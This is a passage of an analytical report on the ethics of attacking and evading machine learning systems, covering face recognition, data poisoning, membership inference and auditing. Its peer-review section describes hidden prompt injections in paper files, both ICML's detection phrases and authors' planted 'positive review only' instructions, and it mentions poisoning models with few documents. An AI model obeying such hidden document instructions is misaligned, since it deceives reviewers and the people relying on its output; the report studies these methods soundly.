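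The benefits also vary by location. In a six-month trial at London railway stations, British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one alert, which was false and led to no arrest. The trial cost over £320,000, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. By contrast, fixed cameras in Croydon scanned 470,000 faces and led to 173 arrests. The Met also says crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier, Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the cameras from other changes in Croydon.

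None of these figures measures evasion. A wanted man who dodges the camera sets off no alert, so he doesn't appear in the statistics. The arrests give an idea of how many police might lose to effective evasion, but they aren't evidence that anyone is using it.

If evasion became common, the police could respond by lowering the threshold for a match, and the additional false alerts would affect people who had not tried to evade the system. The laboratory's finding would not apply to those alerts if the threshold went below 0.6, the lowest the Met uses.

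In May 2026 the Met used the technology at a protest for the first time, placing cameras on the approaches to an anti-immigration march in central London. It cited intelligence about a possible threat from someone attending. Marchers who had committed no crime also passed the cameras.

### Poisoned data and bystanders

Poisoning can harm people outside the dispute. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an online movement that wants to feed false and corrupted material to future models until they are too unreliable to use. Its targets are large companies, but anyone who collects public web pages could pick up the same material.

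Suppose activists publish hundreds of pages of false medical advice for a chatbot company to scrape. A university gathers the same pages into a public data set. A small developer uses the data set to train a model that summarises patients' notes, and a hospital buys it. Neither the developer nor the hospital scraped anything, and the patient may not know that a model is involved. A bank that builds its customer service on a ready-made language model can inherit the fault too.

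The company that the activists meant to hurt may suffer least, because it can filter its data, compare sources and retrain a damaged model. A developer with two employees will probably use the public data set as it is. Brunton and Nissenbaum's defence of obfuscation doesn't cover this case, because it justifies harm only to the powerful party, not to the hospital's patients.

This chain of events is plausible, but there is no record of it happening. Enough false pages would have to survive filtering at each stage to change the final model's behavior, although the experiment with 250 documents suggests that the number needed may be small. The objection is also much stronger against false medical advice than against an illustrator's cloak. A cloaked drawing doesn't misinform readers, and any damage it does to a model is more likely to affect the model's images than its medical advice.

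### How widely researchers hold the view

The best evidence on researchers' attitudes comes from *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021), a study of why the field had built so few tools for resisting machine learning systems. It used the broader impact statements that NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, began requiring in 2020. Authors had to discuss the ethical aspects of their work and its good and bad consequences for society.

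The researchers searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for fragments such as "adversar", "robust", "poison", "steal" and "attack", and found 154 papers. They read these and kept the 91 that dealt with attacks on a model's operation or defences against such attacks. Three of the 91 had no impact statement, which left 88.

The four researchers analysed the statements by inductive coding, which means reading part of the material to find recurring themes and then labelling every item by those themes. They all began with most of the 16 papers the conference had singled out as "spotlights", and settled on two assumptions to look for: that robustness is good in itself, whatever the system does, and that attackers are bad and defenders good. They dropped a third theme, that technology is neutral, because they couldn't judge it reliably from the statements. All four then coded each spotlight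 paper, two randomly assigned coders read each of the others, and they discussed disagreements until they reached consensus.

| Assumption in the statement | Present | Absent or rejected | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness is good in itself | 62 | 11 | 15 |
| Attackers are bad and defenders good | 38 | 8 | 42 |

The paper's summary attributes both assumptions to "most" adversarial machine learning researchers at the conference. This is clear for the first assumption (62 of 88, or 70%) but less clear for the second (38 of 88, or 43%). Of the 46 statements that took a position on attackers, 38 (83%) made the second assumption. Whether most researchers hold it therefore depends on what the other 42 thought, which can't be determined from their statements.

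The method probably also made support for robustness look stronger than it is. A search for "robust" in titles finds people who work on robustness and can be expected to value it. The sample also includes a paper on estimating averages from data with extreme values, a topic that gives researchers little reason to think about protesters. The study left out membership inference, which has an obvious use for subjects. The coders had also argued for protective uses before they began, and they don't report how often they agreed before discussing a case.

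The statements are weak evidence of belief, because authors wrote them to satisfy a rule and 58 of the 88 mainly repeated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) studied a sample of statements from the whole conference and found that they differed in how specific and how certain they were about consequences. A sentence about making AI safe may express a conviction, or an author may have written it hurriedly to meet the deadline.

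Some of the omissions are still informative. Twenty-three statements mentioned security, most often the worry that an adversary would misuse a published attack, and only 13 mentioned other harms to society. Authors who named a specific application mostly chose self-driving cars and healthcare, where nearly everybody wants the system to resist attack. Military bodies helped fund 32 of the 91 papers. The authors generally did not discuss how their funding might affect the consequences of their work, though military funding alone doesn't show that the funders influenced anyone's opinions.

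Later evidence points the same way but measures other things. Al-Maliki and colleagues call attacks neutral tools and observe that most work in the field does not prioritize socially beneficial applications. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critical survey of research on evasion, found that much of the effort goes into making models robust and too little into securing the systems around them. Neither paper asked researchers what they think of evaders. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) surveyed professionals, but only 12 of them.

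*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023) looked at computer vision more broadly, linking more than 19,000 research papers to more than 23,000 patents that built on them. Of the papers and patents its researchers annotated by hand, 90% made it possible to extract data about people. This suggests that the field is accustomed to treating people as material for analysis, although researchers can enable a use without approving of it.

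Some security specialists also seem to be taking a broader view. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a workshop report, recommends that security specialists consult researchers who study bias, and participants wanted more contact with the communities that AI systems affect. Some participants thought that weaknesses in AI resemble algorithmic bias more than ordinary software bugs in some important respects. People can reasonably disagree about whether a model's behaviour is a fault, whereas they usually agree that a software bug is one.

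### Governing use by law or by leaving flaws

Whether robustness is good depends on how the system is used. A face recogniser that no mask can defeat could protect a hospital's drug store, but it could also help a government imprison its critics. Most of the statements in the NeurIPS study did not address this, but one paper by Yang and colleagues acknowledged that no technique for improving robustness can be restricted to beneficial applications. The engineer's argument that a flaw can't be left open only for protesters also applies to defences, since a defence published for hospitals is available to governments too.

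People who hold this view reply that courts and legislatures should decide who may use a system and for what, and that engineers should then make the permitted systems work. Flaws are a poor way to limit a system's use because they protect only people with technical knowledge, disappear with the next update, and cannot be appealed. An engineer who deliberately left a flaw in a police system would also be making policy in secret for a public that had no say, which is the same complaint that defenders of evasion make about operators.

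Britain shows that this can work, though slowly. In April 2026 the High Court ruled that the Met's use of live face recognition was lawful, rejecting a challenge by Big Brother Watch and a community worker whom the system had misidentified. But Parliament had never passed a law specifically about the technology. The Home Office concedes in its *Options assessment consultation on a new legal framework* that oversight is a patchwork of different bodies and is difficult to understand. The government now plans a specific law and a regulator with the power to pause deployments, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. In the same article, the head of a privacy technology company points out that the government has yet to say who may see the data, how they may reuse it and how long they may keep it.

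The police had scanned millions of faces before this plan appeared. A Londoner who objected then could complain, campaign or help to pay for a lawsuit, and the lawsuit failed. On the security view, she should accept that result as she would accept other laws she dislikes. That is reasonable in a country where she can vote against the policy and a regulator may soon be able to suspend it. It is harder to justify in a country without independent courts, where the government that runs the system also makes the law that is supposed to govern its use.

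In a 2020 paper, Albert and colleagues propose a compromise in which vendors would refuse to harden systems for clients who are likely to use them to violate human rights, such as a government that wants its face recogniser to withstand protesters' disguises. The decision would rest with the vendor, who knows who the customer is, because the model can't distinguish between motives. They draw on attempts to control commercial spyware, and acknowledge that voluntary rules have had limited success in stopping governments that systematically violate human rights. Clients who are refused could also still use defences that researchers have already published.

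## The view that attacks are legitimate as tests and audits

People who take a middle view of adversarial techniques accept an attack if it produces knowledge about a system and the attacker limits the harm. A court, for example, can't rule sensibly on a credit-scoring system without knowing what it does, and the system's owner may not know or may prefer not to tell. The middle view is narrower than the view that people may evade systems used on them. Under it, a researcher may submit 1,000 cloaked photographs to a face recogniser and publish the match rate. It doesn't settle whether a teacher may cloak her holiday photographs, because she learns nothing that anyone else can use.

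### Testing with and without an invitation

Red teaming usually happens at the operator's invitation. A company about to release a language model might give outside testers an ordinary account, or a version with some safeguards switched off. The company and the testers agree beforehand on which systems the testers may touch, what they may do with anything they find, and who receives the report. The findings are often rates, such as the share of attempts in which the model did something the company forbids. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing what access the testers had, because a test with the safeguards off measures what the model is able to do rather than what a customer could get from it.

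Invited testers have permission and good access to the system, but the operator chooses the questions and can often keep the answers private. A lender might ask a red team whether fraudsters can obtain loans and never ask whether its model treats black applicants worse. An uninvited auditor can ask that question and publish the answer, but she usually has only a customer's access and may face legal claims even if she harms nobody.

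Both a model's owner and an outsider can use membership inference. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) notes that an owner can run it before deployment to assess how well the model protects privacy. The owner can check every result against the training data. An outsider who uses it to claim that a model was trained on her data can't do this, and the owner may try to refute her claim.

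### Whether a model was trained on someone's data

Membership inference began as an attack on privacy. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tested models built with commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon. They had only black-box access, so they trained a second model to recognise how the target's answers differed between records it had been trained on and other records. One of their data sets came from hospital discharges, so finding that someone's record was in it would reveal that they had been a patient. An auditor can use the same leak to check, on a person's behalf, whether a model was trained on their record.

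The simplest test uses the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a record. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so examples with a low loss are on average more likely to be members of the training set, as *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) explains. A language model has a low loss on a passage if it gives each successive word a high probability. The test classifies a record x as a member when ℓ(f, x), the loss of model f on x, is below some threshold.

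Any competent language model has a low loss on "Thank you for your letter", whether or not it was trained on that particular letter. More recent tests therefore use a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed loss would be with and without x in the training data:

Λ = p(ℓ(f, x) | f trained with x) / p(ℓ(f, x) | f trained without x)

A ratio far above 1 points to membership. But suppose a novelist brings such a result to court. The judge should ask how often the test would accuse a company that had never used her book. This is the test's false-positive rate:

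FPR = Pr(the test says "member" | f trained without x)

Researchers who train their own small models can estimate this rate by training many of them without x and counting the false accusations. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can do this for a large commercial model. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and even if they did, retraining would be too expensive.

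One way around this is to run the test on articles published after the company collected its data, since the model can't have been trained on them. If the test rarely flags these, it seems reliable. But newer articles discuss newer events, so the model may predict older articles better even if it wasn't trained on those either. A subtler problem is that the comparison varies the article and keeps the model fixed. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that wasn't in the training data. The model's loss on it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, depending on randomness in training, while its loss on every comparison text is 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would never flag the comparison texts, but it would wrongly flag this text half the time.

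Other researchers have tried to remove the difference in time by comparing papers from the month before a model's cut-off date with papers from the month after. This gives little evidence of whether the model was trained on older works, such as a novel from 1998. The company may also have collected its papers a year before the official cut-off. Both sets would then contain only papers the company never used, and the test would miss the older ones it did use.

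A third method compares the published text with unpublished drafts, but final versions tend to differ in quality from drafts, and publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model that wasn't trained on her books would still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter", because it would have been trained on reviews, encyclopaedia articles and fan pages about him. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a book doesn't show that it was trained on the book, although some authors have offered this ability as evidence against OpenAI.

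This is a strong argument against treating membership inference as proof, but people may need less than proof. Albert and colleagues have in mind its use by people deciding whether to sue a face recognition company. If a woman in that position found an unusually low loss on many of her pictures, that could be a reason to ask a court for the company's records, which would settle the matter. But she couldn't tell the court how often such a result would occur if the company had not trained on her pictures.

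### Marks chosen at random

An owner can calculate the false-positive rate if she adds something random to her data before publishing it. Suppose a newspaper makes a list of 1,000 meaningless strings, draws one at random and hides it in the code of a web page. After the model comes out, the newspaper computes the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and checks whether the published string has the lowest. If the model wasn't trained on the page, the probability of that result is at most 1 in 1,000.

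The calculation works because the newspaper knows how it chose the string. An innocent model may find one of the strings easiest for some accidental reason, but the draw was no more likely to pick that string than any other. More generally, if there are N candidates and the newspaper accuses whenever the published one is among the k lowest, then

FPR ≤ k/N

For any fixed model, at most k of the N strings can be among the k lowest, so a string drawn at random is one of them with probability at most k/N. This bound holds for every innocent model, so auditors don't need to train any to estimate the false positive rate. With 1,000 strings, accepting the ten lowest gives a false positive rate of at most 1%.

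The bound holds only if the string is so meaningless that nobody quotes it or writes about it. Otherwise the Harry Potter problem returns. The newspaper also has to show that it didn't choose the "published" string after seeing the results, for instance by lodging the list and the draw with a notary. And it has to report every attempt, because a newspaper that marks 1,000 articles separately should expect about one to rank first by chance.

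Failure to detect the string, however, proves very little, because the company may have removed hidden code or the model may not have memorised a string that appeared once in its training data. The newspaper also needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Marks don't help with data that a company collected before they were added.

A text watermark is a pattern of word choices throughout the writing. A random key divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and the software that produces the text favours green words. A model trained on enough of this text picks up traces of the preference. Zhang and colleagues report that these traces can be detected when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. To detect the watermark, a test counts the green words. In one example, a text contains 28 when about 9 would be expected by chance,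 which has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ without a watermark.

For older data, Zhang and colleagues recommend showing that the model can reproduce a long and unusual passage almost word for word, as The New York Times alleged in its lawsuit against OpenAI. They treat the chance of a model doing this without training on the passage as negligible. That is very plausible for a page of a newspaper article but, unlike the bound for random marks, it depends on a judgement about which outputs are plausible.

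### Copying a closed credit or hiring model

Membership inference concerns the data used to train a model, but someone who has been refused a loan or a job interview is more likely to want to know how the model decides. The simplest test is to submit pairs of applications that differ only in one respect, such as a name associated with a particular ethnic group, and compare the decisions. This doesn't require a copy of the model, but it can miss discrimination through proxies. If a lender never asks about race but relies heavily on postcodes, changing the name will have no effect, yet people from one group may still be refused far more often.

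The auditor can use model extraction to look for such patterns. She trains a surrogate on the lender's answers, then checks it on applications she didn't use for training. If it agrees with the lender's model often enough, she can run a realistic population of applicants through it, compare approval rates between groups, and see how the rates change when she removes the postcode. This analysis requires no further queries to the lender.

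The copy's errors limit what she can conclude. Suppose it agrees with the original on 97% of test applications in each of two groups, and approves 62% of one group and 58% of the other. The original's approval rate for each group could be up to three points higher or lower than the copy's, so the real gap could be anything from ten points in the same direction to two points in the opposite direction. She could narrow this range by sending the lender more of the applications the copy is least certain about. She also needs to know what the lender's real applicants look like, because a gap among invented applicants may not exist among real ones.

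Albert and colleagues suggested such audits but did not carry one out. The method also creates problems for others. Invented applications take up the time of any staff who process them, and a fraudster could use a published copy as a surrogate to prepare his own application. An auditor can avoid the second problem by publishing the approval rates and keeping the copy private, but this makes her work harder for other researchers to check.

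### How altered images revealed WeChat's filter

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, carried out this kind of uninvited audit on WeChat, the Chinese social media platform run by Tencent, to study how it censors images. Earlier work had shown that WeChat filtered images in chats by comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from files. Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This* (2018) reports that the filter on Moments, a feature similar to Facebook's timeline, was more complicated and still recognised a banned image after some modifications.

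Citizen Lab's *How WeChat Filters Images for One Billion Users* describes a series of tests of which images the filter rejected and which it allowed. The researchers could study the filter by changing one property of a banned picture. If the changed picture gets through, the filter probably depends on that property, and if it remains blocked, the filter probably doesn't.

The tests revealed two algorithms. One reads any text in the picture and looks for sensitive content. Like many standard text readers, it first converts the picture to greyscale and then merges neighbouring shapes into characters. The other checks whether the picture resembles any on a blacklist, so somebody has to choose which pictures to list. *An analysis of automatic image filtering on WeChat Moments* reports that this second algorithm does not use machine learning to classify what a picture shows.

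A follow-up study, Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This 2* (2019), found that WeChat also applied both kinds of analysis to chats in real time. An index of hashes of sensitive files made this possible, since comparing hashes is much faster than analysing a picture.

The Citizen Lab researchers used what they learned about the Moments filter to make images that evaded both of its algorithms. They could hardly have explained the filter without also showing how to evade it, because the evidence for how a filter works is partly what gets past it. From the published findings, users could learn what the platform was suppressing and how, and Tencent could learn what to repair. The researchers hoped that others would use their methods to study censorship on other platforms.

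Someone could apply the same methods to a filter that compares uploads with known images of child abuse. That study would also produce knowledge, but publishing its details could help people distribute the images. People who hold the middle view therefore have to judge the system under test. They can say that auditing either filter is legitimate, but that only those auditing the censor's filter should publish what gets through.

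### Hidden instructions to detect language models in peer review

In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) audited its reviewers by hiding instructions in the papers it sent them. The instructions were invisible to human readers but affected language models. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), who include the conference's programme chairs, confirmed this in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*.

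ICML had one rule that banned reviewers from using language models and another that allowed them to use the models for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Reviewers who strongly preferred the second rule did not have to work under the first. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the paper's file to include both phrases in any review. A reviewer who gave the file to a language model and pasted its answer into the form would probably submit both phrases. In trials before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

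The test flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban, and a person checked each case. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of these reviewers, who had been reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work. The rejections also affected co-authors who had broken no rule.

The random choice of phrases matters for the same reason as the newspaper's random string. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who supplied the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, point out that a detector based on style will repeatedly accuse a person who happens to write like a language model. Phrases drawn at random have nothing to do with anyone's style. The organisers put the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of falsely flagging even one review written under the ban, at 0.0001.

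An ordinary detector would do much worse at this scale. The ban covered about 53,000 reviews. If 1% of them broke it, and a detector caught 70% of violations and wrongly flagged 1% of honest reviews, it would catch 371 violators and accuse 525 honest reviewers. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) use this kind of reasoning in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* to argue that a conference should fix its error rate in advance and give the accused a way to contest a finding. ICML published its error rate eight days after announcing the rejections. The announcement describes the manual checks but doesn't mention an appeal.

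The test was much worse at finding violations. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a later anonymous survey in which 165 of 732 reviewers under the ban, or 22.5%, admitted using a language model. The test flagged 506 reviewers, fewer than one in twenty of those under the ban. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the survey excluded people already caught and its respondents chose to take part. But much of the gap is expected, because the test can't catch someone who uses a model only to polish her own sentences and never gives it the paper. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), which applies the idea to students' homework, does not claim that a missing mark proves honest work, since a student could retype the question.

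Some reviewers in the survey praised the method but called it "already obsolete", because people and newer models could get round it. The organisers said that it was easy to circumvent and had been public for almost the whole review period. It therefore mostly caught careless people. Other respondents thought that unenforceable rules punish only honest reviewers.

It is also unclear how much harm the ban prevented. Kim and colleagues randomly moved some papers from the permissive rule to the ban and found almost no effect on scores or acceptances, although many reviewers under each rule disobeyed it. Still, for 29% of the main-track papers, authors had insisted on the ban, and they had an interest in its enforcement whatever its effect on scores.

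NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, used hidden instructions later in 2026 and met more open resistance. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer objected that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on. He had noticed an instruction in a paper, assumed its authors had put it there to cheat, and rejected the paper. He withdrew the rejection when he found instructions in a second one. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, said researchers there had shown "overwhelming support".

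Another reviewer, Sara Atito, told The Transmitter that she had found the same instruction in all four of her papers. If the phrases did not vary, ICML's guarantee, which depends on a random draw, doesn't carry over to NeurIPS. A person might also easily write reported examples such as "The claims of the paper". The NeurIPS committee declined to discuss the details, saying that this would make the measure less effective, so outsiders can't work out its error rate.

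Auer's suspicion was reasonable, because authors have used the same device to cheat. The Decoder reports that the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions such as "positive review only" in at least 17 research papers. ICML's 2025 organisers, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), treated this as misconduct even if the reviewer was breaking the rules by using a language model. They compared it to offering a bribe, which is wrong even if the reviewer may not accept it. They considered hidden instructions acceptable if the instructions only detected the use of a language model. In 2026 ICML again forbade authors to insert instructions, but said it would not penalise instructions meant only to detect language models. The cheat and the test both exploit a model's tendency to follow instructions in a document. Like the middle view, the conference distinguishes them by whether the author obtains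 a better score or only information.

### Scope, data, disclosure and outsiders

An auditor can show good faith by deciding beforehand what she wants to know and how many queries she needs. About 1,000 suitably chosen applications from each group are enough to estimate a lender's approval rate for that group to within roughly three percentage points. Someone who sends a million applications, or who finds other customers' files and starts downloading them, is doing more than the audit needs.

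A tester needs to take as much care with what she learns about people as with what she learns about the model. A patient who tests whether a hospital's model was trained on her own record exposes nobody else. If she tests her neighbour's record, she may discover that the neighbour was in hospital. An auditor who needs many records can ask their owners for permission and publish only totals.

Security researchers often report a flaw privately and give the operator time to repair it before they publish. This makes sense for a flaw in software that reads medical scans, because patients are at risk until the hospital fixes it. It made much less sense for WeChat, where private notice would have helped only the censor. A lender given early notice could change its model before anyone else had confirmed the discrimination. The auditor can guard against this by keeping dated records of every application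 and answer, or by having a second team repeat the test before notifying the lender.

The most important limit is that tests should not harm people who are neither testing the system nor running it. This concern is most serious in physical tests, and tests on people in front of cameras have ethical problems of their own. A researcher can find out on a closed track whether a car misreads a stop sign altered with a sticker. If she puts the same sticker on a sign at a public junction, she may learn slightly more about the car, but she also endangers drivers who have not agreed to take part.

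## Whether protection and attack are the same technique

A protester and a burglar who hide from a face recogniser may exploit the same weakness, though their situations can differ. Al-Maliki and colleagues hold that attack research and protective uses share their underlying technology but differ in goals, applications and threat model. Writing out the two problems confirms that the technology is shared. The differences are also real, but most of them come from the evader's circumstances, which can be the same for a dissident and a swindler.

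### One problem with two standards of success

An attacker looks for a perturbation r such that

f(x + r) ≠ f(x), with ‖r‖ ≤ ε

In their 2026 survey of protective uses, Zhang and colleagues have the protector look for an altered version x̃ of her picture x such that

F(g(x̃)) ≠ y, with d(x, x̃) ≤ ε

F is the unwanted pipeline, such as a face search engine, and y is the output it is built to produce, such as her name. The function d measures how different the two pictures look, and g is whatever the operator does to the picture first, from routine compression to deliberate purification. If x̃ = x + r and g doesn't change the picture, this is the same as the attacker's problem.

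Attackers' inputs also have to withstand processing. A spammer who hides an advertisement in a picture needs it to survive the mail provider's compression, and Al-Maliki and colleagues point out that a real attacker has to get an input through every filter in a system before it reaches the model. The survey's formula has one exception, for marks that prove where an image came from. The owner wants a chosen checker V to recognise the mark after processing, so her condition is V(g(x̃)) = 1.

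The two sides differ in how often the condition has to hold. Someone who wants to get malware past a scanner can prepare many versions, and he succeeds if

F(g(x̃ᵢ)) ≠ y for at least one version i

with F and g as they are today. A teacher who puts her holiday photographs online needs

F(g(x̃ᵢ)) ≠ y for every photograph i, every F and every g that an operator may later use

because a single photograph that links her face to her name may be enough for a stranger to find her.

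Suppose someone publishes 50 photographs of herself, and each evades a face search engine with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all 50 evade it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and on average the engine recognises her in five. Now suppose an attacker's method works only one time in ten, but he can make 50 independent attempts. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. He is far more likely to achieve his goal, even though her method is nine times as reliable, because he needs only one success and she needs all 50.

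The photographs are unlikely to be independent, however, because one tool cloaks them all and one recogniser processes them all. If they always succeeded or failed together, all 50 would evade the engine with probability 90%, and 50 attempts would give the attacker no better chance than one. In a more realistic, intermediate case, there might be an 80% chance that the engine uses a model on which each cloak works 99% of the time, and a 20% chance that it uses one on which each works 54% of the time. The average is still 90%, but the chance that all 50 evade the engine is about 48%, higher than if the photographs were independent. If the engine uses the second model, it recognises her in about 23 photographs at once.

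Correlation therefore improves her chance of complete success but makes her failures larger. The attacker can reduce the correlation by changing his method between attempts, but she can't change hers once the pictures are online.

### Why black-box access is harder on protectors

Attack researchers treat white-box access as the worst case because a defence that withstands someone who knows every weight should also withstand someone who knows less. A person using a cloak for protection seldom has such access, so she can infer little from the cloak's success under white-box conditions. Her protection depends on whether the cloak transfers to models whose weights she doesn't know.

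The published work reflects this. Al-Maliki and colleagues report that white-box studies dominate research on attacks, whereas the survey by Zhang and colleagues classes 37 of its 43 privacy filters, most of them for faces, as black-box. The survey compares protections on three axes:

| Axis | Weakest evidence | Intermediate | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferability: what the designers knew about the target | White-box | Grey-box (shared components, such as a public base model) | Black-box (surrogates only) |
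| Adaptability: what processing they tested | None, against a fixed pipeline | Routine compression and resizing | Adaptive countermeasures |
| Deployment readiness: where they tested it | Their own laboratory | Outside services or human volunteers | Sustained use |

The axes are independent. A cloak may transfer well to an unknown model and still fail when the operator processes the picture. A listing in the adaptability column means only that someone tested the protection, which may have done badly.

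Black-box access is less of an obstacle for an attacker who can query his target, because he learns from each response. The teacher could pay for access to a commercial recogniser and test her cloak on it, but a different company may be the one that copies her pictures, and her test can't show whether the cloak will work on next year's version.

### The order of moves

Sceptics about protection argue mainly that whoever moves last has the advantage, and that a company collecting photographs can wait. Suppose a search company copies the teacher's cloaked photographs this year. Next year it downloads the same cloaking tool, cloaks a million pictures of people whose names it knows, and trains its recogniser to match the cloaked pictures to the names. It then runs the new recogniser on her old photographs. She can cloak her next pictures differently, but that won't protect the copies the company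 already holds.

Zhang and colleagues call this a first-mover disadvantage. They add that the party moving second has the picture and unlimited attempts, so here the company has the advantages that attackers usually have. An operator who wants to recognise a cloaked face is technically a defender, which is a problem for another claim by Al-Maliki and colleagues, that protective uses outside safety and security do not assume defenders exist.

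The argument is strong against any promise of permanent protection but weaker against more modest claims, because the operator has to know about the cloak and think defeating it is worth the expense. A company that scrapes billions of pictures may not retrain its model to defeat a few thousand cloaked ones. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving up the promise of absolute prevention and measuring the burden a protection imposes.

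How long the evasion has to work also matters. A fraudster who opens a bank account under a false identity can empty it the same afternoon, and the bank's later improvements don't recover the money. One afternoon might also be enough for a protester, but only if the police delete the footage. If they keep it, they can search it again with every new model.

These limits apply whether or not someone has a good reason for using the technique. A swindler who cloaks his own profile photographs also publishes them once, can't test them against the police's facial recognition system and can't recall them later. Some people with good reasons, on the other hand, can revise their protection whenever they like.

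### Spectacles that dodge and impersonate

The closest comparison of the two aims uses a pair of spectacles. In 2016 Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, computed coloured patterns for spectacle frames that made a face recogniser misidentify the wearer. Let L(f(x), c) be the recogniser's loss for person c, which is low when it gives c a high probability. To impersonate a target t, the wearer looks for the perturbation r that solves

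minimise L(f(x + r), t)

and to dodge recognition as herself, c, she solves

maximise L(f(x + r), c)

Switching from one aim to the other means changing the name and reversing the sign. In both cases the researchers confined r to the frames, which covered about 6.5% of the face image, and optimised it over several photographs of the wearer so that it would still work when the wearer's pose changed. They also penalised abrupt colour changes and colours that a printer can't reproduce. Printing a pair cost about 22 cents.

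Three of the researchers wore the resulting frames in front of a camera. They had trained the two target networks to recognise their faces and had white-box access to both. When they tried to avoid being recognised, they succeeded in 80% to 100% of the images, though one man needed larger frames to reach 80% against one of the networks. His first pair failed completely, perhaps because he was the only person in that network's training data who wore glasses. Success at impersonation varied more. One man passed for the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of his images and for John Malkovich in all of them, while another passed for the actor Clive Owen in only 16%.

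Sharif and colleagues note that a success rate of about one in six may be enough at a door that allows unlimited attempts. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would give an 83% chance of at least one success. But when the researchers required a probability of at least 0.85 before accepting a match, none of the images passed for Owen, so repeated attempts would not have helped.

The conditions were easy, with no outside windows in the room and a fixed distance from the camera. The researchers also attacked Face++, a commercial recogniser, with black-box access, but only by editing digital images. All four impersonations they chose succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries.

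The paper's title refers to crime, and the paper concludes that people should use only algorithms that are robust against evasion. Yet it says that harmless people could dodge recognition to protect themselves from excessive surveillance, and Zhang and colleagues list the spectacles among their privacy filters. The same frames can therefore serve as an attack or as protection. Because they look ordinary, any wearer can also plausibly claim that a failure to recognise her was an accident.

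### Disguised writing

Writing style can identify people much as a face can. Stylometry, the statistical analysis of style, can link an anonymous text to its author through habits of vocabulary, grammar and spelling. In 2012 Arvind Narayanan and other researchers tested it on 100,000 bloggers and identified the right author about a fifth of the time, far better than chance.

An author can hide her identity with adversarial stylometry, which means paraphrasing a text to remove her recognizable writing habits while keeping its meaning. In the protector's formula, y is now her name and d measures the change in meaning. She can imitate another writer, machine-translate the text into another language and back, or remove her own quirks by hand. Whistleblowers can use these methods, and so can fraudsters and people who write fake reviews.

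The criterion for success varies with the purpose. A whistleblower may not care if an analyst notices the disguise, as long as the analyst can't tell who wrote the text. A literary forger has to convince readers that a particular author wrote the text, so the forgery fails if they notice the disguise. But a fraudster may want the same thing as the whistleblower, to sound like nobody in particular.

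Both writers also have to act before the analyst does. An analyst who later obtains the disguising program can train a classifier on its output, and by then neither writer can change the texts already in circulation, such as a letter that someone else has filed.

### Hiding an attribute or a training record

Ordinary behaviour can also reveal facts that people never disclosed. An app store could train a classifier on users who state where they live, then use it to guess other users' home cities from their app ratings. Jia and Gong (2018), in *AttriGuard*, used evasion to defend against this. They call the app store the attacker and a program on the user's own device the defender, which reverses the usual terms.

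For each possible city, the program finds the smallest change to the user's ratings that would make a classifier infer that city. It computes these changes on a surrogate classifier because it doesn't know the store's model. It then picks a city at random and applies the corresponding change. With ten cities and an equal chance of each, the store's guess would be little better than chance. But the city the classifier already infers needs no change, while others may need many, so if the user permits few changes, the program picks the original city more often.

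In tests on real Google Play ratings, changing at most four ratings per user on average reduced the accuracy of several classifiers by 75%, including some that had been adapted to the defence. This is better than expected when the attacker can adapt after seeing the defence, perhaps because the program picks a city at random, so knowing the method doesn't reveal which one it picked. But Jia and Gong chose the adaptations themselves, and a company with more data might find a better one. *Defending against Machine Learning based Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples* (2019) lists similar inferences that people might want to block, such as working out someone's location from their phone's sensors.

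*MemGuard* (2019) applies the idea on behalf of the model's operator. Membership inference often relies on a model's confidence scores, the probabilities it gives to each category. Before the user sees these scores, MemGuard sometimes adds noise that turns them into an adversarial example for the attacker's classifier. A hospital could use this noise to stop outsiders from learning who its patients were, and a face recognition company could use the same noise to stop a woman from finding out that it had trained on her photographs.

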